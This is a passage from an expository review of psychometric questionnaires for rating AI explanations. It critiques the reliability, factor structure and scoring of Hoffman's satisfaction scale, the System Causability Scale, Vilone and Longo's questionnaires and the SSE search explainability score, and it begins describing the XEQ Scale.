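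The test could not show how many factors the eight items measure, since a factor analysis needs hundreds of respondents. It also could not separate satisfaction from trust, because the analysis included no measure of trust. There is some reason to doubt that the two are separate, since the scale's last item is about whether the explanation lets the user judge when to "trust and not trust" the system. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps* also based a trust scale on the satisfaction scale, and its four parts are satisfaction, faith, reliance and comprehension.

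### The 2023 version

The journal version of the paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), removes the trust item, leaving seven items, and provides a separate eight-item scale for trust. It also changes "I understand" to "I know" in the first item. Removing the trust item separates the questionnaire more clearly from measures of trust, but it lowers the maximum score from 40 to 35, so researchers can't compare totals from the two versions. They could compare averages per item if the missing item would have scored like the others.

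The journal version leaves out the figures from the panel and the volunteers. In it, Hoffman and colleagues describe their tests as small-scale and call for more psychometric research on XAI scales.

Nobody seems to have published a factor analysis of the satisfaction scale since then. The nearest evidence is a confirmatory factor analysis of related constructs in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, which did not test Hoffman's eight items. It found a correlation of about 0.99 between satisfaction and understandability, which is unsurprising if satisfaction means feeling that one understands, as Hoffman and colleagues define it. Researchers still use the scale, including in four of the 73 user studies that *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* reviewed.

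### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller wrote *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (2020) with doctors in mind, who remain responsible for decisions that an AI system helps them make. The paper uses "explainability" in a technical sense, to mean highlighting the parts of a model or its input that contributed to an output. *Causability* is the extent to which an explanation gives a user the understanding of causes required in a given situation, judged by the explanation's effectiveness and efficiency and the user's satisfaction.

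Causability therefore depends on the user as well as the explanation. If an applicant's postcode affected the bank's decision, a feature-importance list can correctly include it, but the applicant may still not understand why a postcode should lead to a refusal. There may also be no causal answer to give, because, as Holzinger and colleagues point out, most machine learning models work with correlations, and so someone first has to relate the model to a causal account that people can understand.

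Effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction are also the standard criteria of usability, and Holzinger and colleagues adapted their System Causability Scale (SCS) from a usability questionnaire, the System Usability Scale (SUS). John Brooke created the SUS in 1986 at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation as a quick way to measure how usable people think a product is. It has ten items with five response options each. The SCS keeps that format and some of the content.

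| | SCS item, in summary | Closest SUS item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The data included all relevant known causal factors in enough detail | None |
| 2 | I understood the explanations in the context of my work | None |
| 3 | I could change the level of detail | None |
| 4 | I did not need support to understand the explanations | I would need a technical person's support |
| 5 | The explanations helped me to understand causality | None |
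| 6 | I could use the explanations with my own knowledge | I had to learn a lot first (a loose match) |
| 7 | I did not find inconsistencies between explanations | There was too much inconsistency |
| 8 | Most people would learn to understand the explanations quickly | Most people would learn to use the system quickly |
| 9 | I did not need more references, such as medical guidelines | None |
| 10 | I received the explanations in a timely and efficient manner | None |

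Only items 1 and 5 mention causes. Items 3 and 10 are mainly about the interface, and several others would suit a questionnaire on general clarity. In *Measures for explainable AI*, Hoffman and colleagues say that the SCS mixes the goodness of explanations with users' satisfaction. To answer item 1, for example, users must judge whether the data included all the relevant factors. A cardiologist may know enough to do this for data on heart disease, but a refused loan applicant has no way to do it for the bank's data.

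To calculate the score, the researcher adds up the ten ratings, which run from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), and divides by 50. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.2, and answering "neutral" throughout gives 0.6. This makes scores look better than they are to anyone who assumes the scale starts at zero. The SUS avoids this by converting each answer to a number from 0 to 4 before adding them up.

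Holzinger and colleagues illustrated the scale with one doctor from the Ottawa Hospital, who used it to rate the Framingham Risk Tool. The tool estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from seven inputs, including age, smoking and cholesterol. The doctor's ratings added up to 43, for a score of 0.86. If the scale started at zero, the same answers would score about 0.83. The example shows how to calculate a score, but one person's answers cannot provide a reliability estimate or a correlation between items, and the doctor did not rate a worse explanation for comparison.

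### What a scale can inherit

The SUS has been used for decades and has good reliability and a known average score of about 68 out of 100. The SCS shares its format and some of its wording, but these results don't apply to the SCS. Reliability depends on how the particular items vary together, and most of the SCS items are new. The average usability score also can't be used to judge whether a causability score is good.

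Half the SUS items are negatively keyed, but the SCS changed the wording so that agreeing with any item favours the explanation. Items 4, 7 and 9 do this with the word "not". For example, a doctor who needed help has to disagree with "I did not need support", a double negative that is easy to get wrong. The SCS therefore has the awkward negations that Stefana and colleagues warn against, but its items don't help detect people who agree with everything.

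Factor structure can't safely be assumed either. Researchers long treated the SUS as measuring one thing, but in 2009 Lewis and Sauro found two factors, usability with eight items and learnability with two. The factors correlated at 0.66, low enough to score them separately. One of the learnability items corresponds to item 4 of the SCS, but the other has at most a loose match, so the structure of the SUS doesn't predict that of the SCS. A questionnaire's structure can also change even when the wording stays close to the original. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) gave a widely used questionnaire on trust in automation to 1,485 people who rated AI systems, and found two factors instead of the original one.

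When researchers did ask experts about the SCS items, the experts rejected one that came almost directly from the SUS. In *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) translated the scale into Italian and asked 15 experts to judge its items by Lawshe's original rule. Item 8, on whether most people would learn quickly, had a CVR of 0.08, far below the minimum of 0.49, so the researchers removed it. The item probably scored low because users know whether an explanation was clear to them but can only guess about most people.

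Attanasio and Mortezapour kept item 5, on understanding causality, with a reported content validity ratio (CVR) of 0.55, which is impossible with fifteen experts. Eleven votes give 0.47, which fails, and twelve give 0.60, which passes, so it is unclear whether the item closest to the idea of causability met the panel's standard. After the vote, they had five students think aloud while answering, and made minor changes. They did no factor analysis and did not ask anyone to answer twice, and they recommend using the nine-item version with caution until someone has tested its reliability over time.

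Giving the SCS and the SUS to the same people is a direct way to test whether the SCS measures anything beyond usability. If the two scores correlate almost perfectly, causability may be the same thing as usability. Attanasio and Mortezapour mention a study by Alabi and colleagues in which 11 pathologists tried a machine learning tool for predicting the course of tongue cancer and then filled in both questionnaires. That sample is too small to settle the question, because even a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.88.

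## Can one questionnaire serve every explanation method?

A bank that wants to know whether applicants prefer a list of rules or a counterfactual needs a questionnaire that suits both. In 2023, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues observed that XAI still had no standardised procedures for evaluating explanations with people. Giulia Vilone and Luca Longo, of Technological University Dublin, tried to fill part of this gap with a general questionnaire for evaluating the output of any XAI method. They used such a questionnaire to compare two kinds of explanation in 2022, and reported psychometric tests of one in 2023.

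### A tie between two representations

The 2022 study compared its own XAI method with a decision tree, a chart of successive questions that leads to a prediction. Its method produces rules and marks the conflicts between them. Vilone and Longo describe such a method in *A Global Model-Agnostic XAI method for the Automatic Formation of an Abstract* (2022). In their method, a program sorts cases by the model's prediction, finds clusters of similar cases, and turns each cluster into a rule that gives a range for every relevant input.

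Some of these rules contradict each other. In the loan example, one rule might refuse people with low incomes and another approve people who own their homes. Suppose 50 applicants fall under both rules and the model refuses 30 of them. The refusal rule then has a strength of 30/50, or 0.60, against the approval rule, and the approval rule has a strength of 0.40 against the refusal rule. Vilone and Longo count only strengths of at least 0.55, so the refusal rule defeats the approval rule. The user can see the rules and their conflicts as a graph.

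One group of participants worked with the argument-based representation and another with decision trees. The two representations had statistically similar explainability scores on the questionnaire. Decision trees were a demanding comparison because computer scientists generally regard them as easy to understand.

"Statistically similar" usually means a significance test found no difference, which is much weaker than showing there is none. Suppose each group had 20 people and one representation was really better by half a standard deviation. A t-test would detect that difference only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 64 people per group.

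Researchers who want to show that two explanations are about equally good need an *equivalence test*. They decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say half a standard deviation, and check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. With 20 people per group, the interval extends about 0.53 standard deviations on either side of the observed difference, so even identical averages would fail. If the explanations really were equal, about 70 people per group would give an 80% chance of passing.

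Two explanations can also tie because the questionnaire's items are too vague to detect differences between them. Adding a third group that sees a deliberately poor explanation would help to rule this out, because similar scores from all three groups would show that the questionnaire was too insensitive.

Vilone and Longo did find differences between the two kinds of representation when they compared them with computed metrics on five datasets. The argument-based method usually needed fewer rules than a decision tree, but it did worse on other characteristics, such as fidelity to the model. Participants could therefore give the two similar ratings even though one was shorter and less faithful to the model, especially if they had no way to notice the lower fidelity.

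### Ten items and 38 people

A related study at TU Dublin produced a questionnaire with five items on the respondent's background and ten on the explanation. The ten are based on "notions of explainability", the properties an explanation should have according to the XAI literature. Vilone and Longo had reviewed that literature in *Notions of explainability and evaluation approaches for explainable artificial intelligence* (2021). Thirty-eight people each used the questionnaire to rate one of two XAI methods. An exploratory factor analysis (EFA) found one factor behind the ten items, and Cronbach's alpha was 0.81.

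Alpha from a sample is only an estimate. Feldt's method gives a 95% confidence interval for it, on the assumption that the answers are roughly normally distributed and the items measure one factor about equally well. For $k$ items and $n$ people, the interval runs from

$$1-(1-\hat\alpha)\,F_{0.975} \quad\text{to}\quad 1-(1-\hat\alpha)\,F_{0.025}$$

where the two $F$ values come from an F distribution with $n-1$ and $(n-1)(k-1)$ degrees of freedom. With 37 and 333 degrees of freedom they are about 1.55 and 0.59. The interval is therefore $1 - 0.19 \times 1.55$ to $1 - 0.19 \times 0.59$, or about 0.71 to 0.89. So the reliability could be barely acceptable or very good, but it is unlikely to be poor.

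The number of factors is much less certain. The usual rule of ten respondents per item would require 100 people for the ten items, and the sample had 38. An alpha of 0.81 with ten items implies an average correlation between items of about 0.30. With 38 people, the 95% confidence interval for a single observed correlation of 0.30 runs from −0.02 to 0.57. The factor analysis relies on 45 correlations that are all about this uncertain.

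A questionnaire with two factors could easily have produced the same results. Suppose five items measure clarity and five measure usefulness, with correlations of 0.40 within each group and 0.22 between them. The average correlation is again 0.30 and alpha is again 0.81, although the two factors correlate at only 0.55. Parallel analysis could well miss the second factor, because the second eigenvalue is 1.5, and random answers from 38 people to ten unrelated items typically have a second eigenvalue of about 1.6.

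The 38 people were also split between two methods, with each person rating only one. If one method scored a full standard deviation higher on every item, the items would correlate at 0.20 in the combined data even if they were unrelated among people who rated the same method. That alone would give an alpha of 0.71. The single factor might then reflect only that one method was better in ten separate ways. Checking this requires a separate analysis for each method, and about 19 people per method are far too few for that.

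### The 2023 questionnaire

*Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test for the Evaluation of Explanations Produced* (2023) describes a fuller process. Vilone and Longo saw explainability as having many facets, so they wrote questions to cover various ones. They piloted a first version and used the results to write a second. They examined the second version's internal structure with exploratory factor analysis, its reliability with Cronbach's alpha, and its construct validity by comparing the distribution of answers with a set of quantitative metrics.

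The paper's abstract describes the questionnaire as promising, valid and reliable, but omits the names of the facets, the numbers of items, participants and factors, and any alpha values. The pilot and revision make it an advance on the questionnaires from Hoffman's and Holzinger's groups. But neither an EFA nor alpha can confirm what the items measure, so the case for validity depends heavily on the comparison with metrics, which few developers of explanation questionnaires have tried.

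### What agreement with a metric can prove

The abstract doesn't specify the metrics either, but Vilone and Longo had already assembled eight for rule-based explanations. In *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (2021), they used these to compare five methods of extracting rules from neural networks. The last column below shows which metrics a reader could judge from the rules alone.

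| Metric | What it measures | Visible to a reader? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | How many rules there are | Yes |
| Average rule length | How many conditions a rule has | Yes |
| Fraction of classes | Share of possible outcomes that at least one rule predicts | Yes, if the reader knows the outcomes |
| Fraction overlap | How far the rules cover the same cases | Partly |
| Completeness | Share of cases that some rule covers | Partly |
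| Correctness | Share of cases that the rules classify correctly | No |
| Fidelity | Share of cases in which the rules match the model's prediction | No |
| Robustness | Whether small changes in the input leave the rules' predictions unchanged | No |

If ratings of clarity fall as the number of rules rises, that is reasonable evidence that the clarity items work, since readers can see how long a list is and often prefer a short one. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an earlier review by the same researchers, describes studies in which users of simulation-based training systems preferred explanations with fewer elements. But this result would support only the items about clarity or length, and the bank could have counted the rules without a questionnaire.

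A correlation between ratings and fidelity is harder to interpret. If the bank showed two groups of applicants the same rules, but secretly replaced the system behind them for one group, fidelity would be low for that group and high for the other. The applicants would still see the same text, so their ratings should be the same on average. If ratings rise with fidelity in a real study, the more faithful explanations probably also differed in some visible way, perhaps by being better organised. The correlation would then not be evidence that people can recognise a faithful explanation.

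Disagreement between a questionnaire and a metric also doesn't show which one is at fault. Either may measure its target poorly, or both may be sound but measure different things, as with the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow.

In their 2021 paper, Vilone and Longo define explainability as the transparency and understandability of a model's inner workings "as perceived by end-users". By this definition, users' ratings are closer to explainability than a count of rules is, so it is doubtful that metrics should decide the matter. Metrics need to be checked against ratings at least as much as ratings against metrics, and researchers cannot use each to validate the other without some independent evidence.

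The eight metrics also conflict with one another. Vilone and Longo applied them to rules from neural networks for fifteen datasets and found too little evidence to call any of the five methods superior. A total questionnaire score ranks the methods in only one order, so it can't match every metric. A researcher who compares it with all eight will probably find that it agrees with some and not others, and could present either result as the important one.

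The number of explanations matters more here than the number of people. Every person who rates the same ruleset shares the same fidelity value, so a thousand ratings of two rulesets provide only two points for a comparison with fidelity. If the ratings were unrelated to any metric, each metric would have a 50% chance of ranking the two rulesets in the same order as the ratings. With eight independent metrics, the chance that at least one agrees would be over 99%. Real metrics are not independent, which lowers the figure, but a chance match remains a risk. With three rulesets, a given metric would match the order of the ratings by chance one time in six, and with four, one time in twenty-four.

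In a more convincing test, researchers would predict which items should follow which metrics, then change one property at a time. For example, the bank could add redundant rules to an explanation without changing what the rules predict. Ratings of brevity should fall, while ratings of whether the rules seem true should stay about the same. If both fell equally, the questionnaire would probably be measuring general approval. Researchers could use the metrics to check that they had changed only the intended property, but the evidence for validity would come from the pattern of ratings.

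### Comparable scores or fitting questions

Even a questionnaire that passed this test for rules might not work for other kinds of explanation. Vilone and Longo divide the output of XAI methods into numbers, rules, text, images and mixtures of these. Items that apply to all of them have to be fairly abstract, such as "the explanation was easy to understand". Understanding a list of rules means following its conditions and exceptions, while understanding a heat map (an image that colours the areas that mattered most) means recognising what the colours mark. Equal ratings may therefore reflect quite different experiences.

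Irrelevant items can also distort a comparison. Suppose a general questionnaire has ten items, including three about conflicts between rules that do not apply to a counterfactual. Applicants give the counterfactual 4.5 on the seven relevant items and the neutral 3 on the others, for an average of 4.05. A ruleset that scores 4.2 on every item then looks better, although the counterfactual scored higher on all seven relevant items. A "does not apply" option would remove the neutral answers, but the two averages would then come from different sets of items.

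Specific questionnaires avoid these problems and can cover the faults of a particular format. For an argument-based explanation, a useful item would be whether the applicant could tell which rule prevailed when two conflicted. Longo later worked on a specific instrument too, the Feature Understandability Scale. Rossberg and colleagues needed separate versions of it for numerical inputs (eight items) and categorical inputs (nine items). However, scores from a questionnaire about rules can't be compared directly with scores from one about heat maps. Each new format also needs its own items, participants and validation, which is a lot of work in a field where even general questionnaires have been tested on few people.

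A short general questionnaire with a few format-specific items makes more sense for the bank's choice between methods. The bank should score the format-specific items separately and use them to improve the explanation it chooses. The general items should all apply to every method, such as whether the applicant understood the explanation and found it useful. Whether such items work equally well for each format still has to be tested. The Dublin work offers little evidence so far, since both explanations in the 2022 comparison presented decision rules and the ten-item study covered only two methods. To test whether the questionnaire is general, several hundred people would have to rate rules, heat maps, texts and counterfactuals with the same items, and the factor structure would have to hold in each format.

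## What do searchers' answers reveal about the explainability of a search engine?

The ten-item questionnaire from Dublin had only 38 respondents, too few to settle how many factors it measures. Chen and Eickhoff (2024), in *Evaluating Search System Explainability with Psychometrics and Crowdsourcing*, collected 540 responses to a much longer questionnaire about search engines. They published the items they kept, the loadings and the fit statistics, so readers can check much of the analysis. They found two factors, *utility* and *roadblocks*, and combined them into a score called SSE (Search System Explainability). However, all the utility items are positively keyed and all the roadblocks items are negatively keyed, so the two factors may reflect the items' wording more than their content.

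### From 26 aspects to 52 items

A search engine is explainable, roughly speaking, if its users can tell why it ranks one page above another. To break this idea into parts, Chen and Eickhoff collected 44 research papers, mainly by searching titles for words such as "interpretability" and "transparency", and kept the 14 that examined some concrete aspect of explainability. They found 26 aspects in these papers, more than twice as many as the twelve properties of Nauta and colleagues. The 26 include trustworthiness, faithfulness, acceptability (whether people would use the system) and simulatability (whether a person could work through the system's steps and reach the same output).

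For each aspect they wrote one positively keyed item and one negatively keyed item, for a total of 52, each rated on a seven-point scale of agreement. Eleven doctoral and postdoctoral researchers checked the items for clarity and accuracy. If both items in a pair measure the same aspect, they should load on the same factor with opposite signs.

### Three interfaces and 459 usable responses

The respondents were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each first used a mock search engine to answer multiple-choice questions on three topics, such as radioactive waste or income tax evasion. Only those who made a serious attempt went on to the questionnaire, where they rated one of three search interfaces. The first had a stacked bar beside each result showing how much each search word had contributed to its position. The second showed relevance and confidence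 scores as percentages, and the third was the plain interface they had already used.

The first two groups were therefore rating a static mock-up that they had not searched with, and its bars showed hypothetical scores. One item is about whether the interface helps the user understand "the true decision making process" of the search engine, but people looking at hypothetical scores can report only an impression of that process.

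People who earn a fixed fee for a long questionnaire may click through it without reading. Chen and Eickhoff looked for three signs of this:

- more than eight identical answers in a row
- inconsistent answers to more than four of the positive and negative pairs
- answers more than two points apart on more than five pairs of very similar questions.

They removed 81 responses, or 15%, and kept 459. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 537 before this step, not 540.) Looking for identical answers catches people who agree with everything, but also removes anyone who was honestly neutral throughout. Checking the pairs keeps people whose answers to opposite items mirror each other, so positive and negative items will look more like exact opposites in the remaining data than in the full sample.

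Chen and Eickhoff also dropped both items for each of five aspects that respondents in general had answered inconsistently: immediacy, efficiency, criticism, completeness and explanation fairness. Completeness meant that the interface describes accurately and fully how the search engine operates, which users can't check.

### One factor or two

That left 42 items. Chen and Eickhoff randomly assigned 200 responses to an exploratory factor analysis (EFA) and the other 259 to a confirmatory factor analysis (CFA). The EFA sample is less than half of the 420 people required by the rule of ten respondents per item, but it meets the looser rule of 200 to 300 in total.

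Kaiser's criterion, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, gave two factors, and parallel analysis gave one. The two methods can differ because eigenvalues can easily exceed 1 by chance in a long questionnaire. Random answers from 200 people to 42 unrelated items typically have a second eigenvalue of about 1.9. A second eigenvalue between 1 and 1.9 in the real data would therefore pass Kaiser's criterion but fail parallel analysis.

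Chen and Eickhoff kept both possibilities open. They ran the EFA again with two factors and removed items that loaded weakly or loaded on both. Nineteen items survived, seven on utility and twelve on roadblocks. Six of them show the pattern:

| Item (some shortened) | Utility | Roadblocks |
|---|---|---|
| I would use this search engine in my everyday life | 0.84 | −0.05 |
| The results match my expectations and I agree with them | 0.76 | −0.20 |
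| I trust that the results are ordered correctly | 0.75 | −0.21 |
| I do not trust that the results are ordered correctly | −0.27 | 0.64 |
| I'm unable to follow how the search engine ordered the results | −0.20 | 0.75 |
| I do not understand why each result is ordered in a certain place | −0.16 | 0.77 |

The 19 items cover 18 aspects, since trustworthiness appears twice. Model fairness, accuracy, and the structure of the results page each lost both their items at this stage. Chen and Eickhoff conclude that users discount these three aspects, but they did not ask respondents which aspects mattered to them. People may care a great deal about a search engine's fairness but be unable to judge it from a mock-up. A high loading also does not show that an aspect is important to users, although Chen and Eickhoff partly interpret the loadings that way.

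They then tested a single-factor model and a "hierarchical" model on the 259 held-out responses. The hierarchical model had utility and roadblocks as separate factors, with a general explainability factor above them.

| Model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 465.08 | 152 | 0.937 | 0.089 | 0.026 |
| Hierarchical, two factors | 327.55 | 150 | 0.968 | 0.068 | 0.021 |

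The hierarchical model fits better than the one-factor model on every index. Its RMSEA of 0.068 meets the limit of 0.07 that Chen and Eickhoff adopt, but not the more common limit of 0.06. The one-factor model's CFI seems to be swapped with a related index in the paper's table. The chi-square values imply a CFI of 0.944, so the one-factor model fits slightly better than its listed CFI indicates.

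The two-factor model can fit better even if its factors, utility and roadblocks, are very similar, because when items load as strongly as these do, even a small departure from a single factor produces a large chi-square. If the items load about equally, the reported values imply a correlation of roughly −0.95 between the two factors, so they would share about 90% of their variance. The one-factor model's SRMR of 0.026 also suggests that the factors are similar, since it means that the model misses the typical correlation between two items by less than 0.03. The second factor is probably statistically real, but it is small, which would also explain why parallel analysis did not find it.

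### Meaning or wording

Chen and Eickhoff interpret the factors as two sides of explainability. Utility is the system's usefulness for some purpose, which is also how many researchers test explanations. Roadblocks are what a system lacks and would need to be fully explainable. They acknowledge that an earlier study of relevance in search, with similar methods, found no such split between positive and negative items. They defend the split by citing research on why people reject products, which treats negative experiences as useful information for designers.

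The utility and roadblocks items differ in both content and keying, and the two differences coincide almost completely, so it is hard to tell which one produced the factors. Most of the utility items are about whether the results are good and the engine is worth using. Eleven of the twelve roadblocks items are about not knowing how the engine works or why it ranked the results as it did. These would be sensible factors, since someone could easily find a search engine useful without knowing how it works. But if keying had nothing to do with the factors, the chance of all seven positive items landing on the seven-item factor would be 1 in 50,388.

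The twelfth roadblocks item helps to separate the two explanations because it is the negative version of the trust item and repeats the positive version nearly word for word. If the factors reflected content, both versions would load on the same factor with opposite signs. Instead, the positive version loads on utility at 0.75, while the negative version loads on roadblocks at 0.64 and on utility at only −0.27. This result favours the wording explanation, but one pair isn't enough to settle the question, and no other pair kept both versions.

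Each roadblocks aspect originally also had a positive item, such as one about understanding the order of the results, and each utility aspect had a negative one. If content determined the factors, some of these dropped items should have stayed on the same factor as their counterparts, but none did.

The CFA doesn't help decide between the explanations. The second half of the sample answered identically worded items, so an effect of wording would appear again.

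Researchers have made this mistake with other questionnaires. In 2009, Lewis and Sauro divided the System Usability Scale into usability and learnability. They withdrew that division in *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale* (Lewis and Sauro, 2017), after analysing 9,156 completed questionnaires. A model with one factor for the positive items and one for the negative items fit the data better (CFI = 0.958) than usability and learnability (0.838) or a single factor (0.799). But Lewis and Sauro consider a division by tone to be of little practical or theoretical interest, and recommend using only the total score.

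Meyer, Alfano and de Bruin (2021) got a similar result in *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale*, which tested 40 items on five intellectual vices, such as closed-mindedness. When they extracted two factors from 799 people's answers, all the positively keyed items loaded on one factor and all the negatively keyed items on the other, except one item that loaded strongly on neither.

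Such a split can come from inattention, a tendency to agree with any statement, or difficulty working out which answer expresses one's view, according to *Using Constrained Factor Mixture Analysis to Validate Mixed-Worded Psychological Scales*. Chen and Eickhoff's checks should have reduced the first two. They do less about the third, and eight of the twelve roadblocks items contain the word "not".

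Another cause affects even careful respondents. *Distorted correlations among censored data* points out that questionnaire items often make extreme statements, and that people who reject such a statement all give the lowest answer, whether they disagree mildly or completely. Someone with a moderate view may reject both "I would use this every day" and "I cannot follow this at all". Such answers weaken the correlations between opposite items more than those between similar items, so the analysis may produce a second factor even though the items measure only one attribute.

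Some statistical models separate the effect of wording from that of content, but Chen and Eickhoff compared two that do not. They also pooled answers from the three interfaces, and differences between the interfaces may have made the items vary together. On the present evidence, it is better to treat the 19 items as one measure than as two.

### How the SSE score works

The score first appeared in Chen and Eickhoff's *SSE* (2023). Its formula is

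$$\text{SSE} = \text{MinMaxNorm}\left(\sum_{f} w_f \sum_{i \in I_f} w_i r_i\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is a person's answer to item $i$, from 1 to 7, and $w_i$ is the item's loading. The inner sum runs over the items $I_f$ that belong to factor $f$, and $w_f$ is the weight of that factor, which is negative for roadblocks. MinMaxNorm rescales the result to range from 0 for the worst possible answers to 1 for the best.

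An invented version has two items per factor, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 for each factor. The factor weights are 0.9 for utility and −0.8 for roadblocks. Someone who finds the search engine useful but rather opaque answers 6 and 5 to the utility items and 5 and 4 to the roadblocks items.

- Utility: $0.9 \times 6 + 0.7 \times 5 = 8.9$
- Roadblocks: $0.9 \times 5 + 0.7 \times 4 = 7.3$
- Weighted sum: $0.9 \times 8.9 - 0.8 \times 7.3 = 2.17$

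The best possible answers (7 to both utility items and 1 to both roadblocks items) would give 8.80, and the worst would give −7.52. The score is therefore $(2.17 + 7.52)/(8.80 + 7.52)$, or 0.59.

In effect, SSE is a weighted average of the answers after reverse scoring. Answering every question neutrally always gives a score of 0.5, unlike on the System Causability Scale.

If all 19 items had equal weight, a searcher who strongly agreed with every item would score 7/19, or 0.37, whereas agreeing with everything on Hoffman's satisfaction scale gives the maximum score. Strong disagreement throughout would give 0.63, because there are more roadblocks items than utility items. Careless answers can still move the score in either direction.

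### Two weights from one correlation

The factor weights $w_f$ have a problem of their own. Chen and Eickhoff took them from the hierarchical model, in which a general factor lies behind both utility and roadblocks. If all the factors are on a standard scale, the equation in *Second Order Factor Models* reduces in this case to

$$\text{corr}(\text{utility}, \text{roadblocks}) = w_U \times w_R$$

The data determine the correlation on the left but not the two individual weights. A correlation of −0.72 could be the product of weights of 0.9 and −0.8, 1 and −0.72, or 0.72 and −1. All three pairs predict the same answers, so fit indices can't distinguish them.

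This is an example of the parameter count rule in Jerry Brunner's handout *Parameter Identifiability Rules*, which states that a model with more unknowns than equations generally has no unique solution. Three first-order factors would be enough, because they would give three correlations for three weights.

Siewert, Brinkhaus and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with a questionnaire on imagination in *Validation of the German Version of the Creative Imagination Scale (CIS)*. They fitted one model with two correlated factors and another with a general factor above the two, and both had a chi-square of 75.98 with 34 degrees of freedom. They explain that the general factor only restates the correlation, and they kept the simpler model. Chen and Eickhoff's hierarchical model has 150 degrees of freedom, one fewer than two correlated factors with 19 items would leave. This suggests that Chen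 and Eickhoff left both of the general factor's weights free, in which case the values they obtained depend partly on the software's settings.

The choice can change which search engine scores higher. Suppose searchers give a second engine 5 and 4 on the utility items and 4 and 3 on the roadblocks items, so it is less useful than the first but also less opaque.

| Factor weights | First engine | Second engine |
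|---|---|---|
| 1 and −0.72 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 0.72 and −1 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The problem probably matters little for the actual SSE data. Standardised weights can't be larger than 1 in size, so if the factors correlate at −0.95, both weights must lie between 0.95 and 1. Any choice in that range gives nearly the same score. The problem would be more serious in a field where the two factors were less closely related, such as medical search, for which Chen and Eickhoff suggest repeating the method. A researcher could then choose the weights and state the reason, for instance that usefulness and understanding matter equally.

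### A test with 100 searchers

To test whether SSE distinguishes an explainable search engine from an ordinary one, Chen and Eickhoff recruited 100 people through Prolific, another website for paid studies. Fifty-six used a plain search engine, and 44 used one with bars like those in the earlier mock-up. This time both engines worked, and the bars showed how much each search word actually contributed to the ranking. Participants searched for the answer to an open question on a topic such as wildlife extinction, then filled in the questionnaire.

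The mean SSE was 0.67 with the bars and 0.44 without them. On the original seven-point scale, after reverse scoring, these scores correspond to average answers of about 5.0 and 3.6.

Chen and Eickhoff checked the difference with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is meant for paired data, such as two ratings by the same person. But each participant had rated only one engine, so the researchers paired different people, using a random 44 of the 56 in the plain group. Random pairing doesn't in itself create false differences, but it discards twelve people's ratings and makes the result depend on the draw. A rank-sum test, which compares separate groups, would have used everyone's ratings. It would almost certainly have found a difference too, because the reported statistic (T = 98, p < 0.001) is more than four standard errors from the value expected by chance.

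This is much stronger known-groups evidence than Hoffman's group obtained from eight volunteers. But the comparison was easy because it was between an explanation and none. A questionnaire that measured only how informative an interface looks would probably have distinguished the two as well.

The answers to individual items give some reason to suspect this. The engine with bars did better on all 19, including whether the results matched the user's expectations, although both engines ranked the same documents by the same method. Its users made more queries, an average of 3.45 against 2.54, so they may have found better results. They may also have liked the interface and rated everything about it more highly. Chen and Eickhoff could test this by giving a third group bars with shuffled values. If that engine also scored about 0.67, SSE would be measuring the presence of an explanation and not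 its quality.

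## How can a whole conversation of explanations be rated?

Participants in Chen and Eickhoff's study rated an interface that gave explanations in one fixed way. With a chatbot, users can ask further questions. In an example from Wijekoon and colleagues, an applicant who was refused a loan asks why and learns that a recent credit inquiry made them look risky. They ask what else would help, and the chatbot replies that their "consolidated risk marker" is 77 and should be above 88. They then ask how the bank calculates this marker, and finally ask for examples of people in a similar position who got credit.

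Each answer is a *single-shot* explanation, and the whole conversation is a *multi-shot* explanation. The answer about the risk marker would probably get a low rating on its own, because it means little until the applicant learns what the marker is. The applicant could still end the conversation well informed. Four clear answers can also make a poor conversation if none covers what the applicant wanted to know. Wijekoon and colleagues therefore rate the whole interaction, which they call an *XAI experience*. They define its quality as the extent to which it satisfies the person's explanation needs, and measure it with a questionnaire called the XEQ Scale (XAI Experience Quality).

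The same group had already needed such a questionnaire for *Tell me more* (Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues, 2024), in which 54 people played loan applicants and questioned a chatbot. One version of the chatbot gave a single explanation per question, while the other let people follow up, for example by asking for a second explanation to check the first. Lacking a more suitable scale, the researchers used six items from Hoffman's satisfaction scale, though they noted that it was not meant for explanation experiences. Ratings were mostly more positive in the follow-up group. More people in that group also stopped after two of the three topics on offer, apparently because they already had what they needed, so counting the topics explored would have made the follow-up chatbot look worse.

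Better ratings don't necessarily mean better decisions. In a preliminary study of 42 people, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues found no difference in performance between conversational help and a question-and-answer format (*Can Conversational Xai Improve User Performance?*).

### Four dimensions and 40 items

The XEQ Scale has 18 items in four dimensions, each rated from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

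| Dimension | Definition | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | How far the experience develops knowledge or competence | 4 | "The experience has improved my understanding of how the AI system works" |
| Utility | How much it contributes to completing a task | 6 | "The experience helped me make more informed decisions" |
| Fulfilment | How far it supports the achievement of "XAI goals" | 5 | "The experience was satisfying" |
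| Engagement | The quality of the interaction between user and system | 3 | "The experience progressed sensibly" |

Wijekoon and colleagues started with 33 items from older scales by Hoffman's and Holzinger's groups. They added seven about interaction, which those scales hardly covered, and then merged duplicates to reduce the 40 items to 32. Thirteen XAI experts, ten from universities and three from industry, looked at three sample experiences and rated each item's relevance and clarity. The researchers used the relevance ratings to cut the list to 18 items and reworded seven of these.

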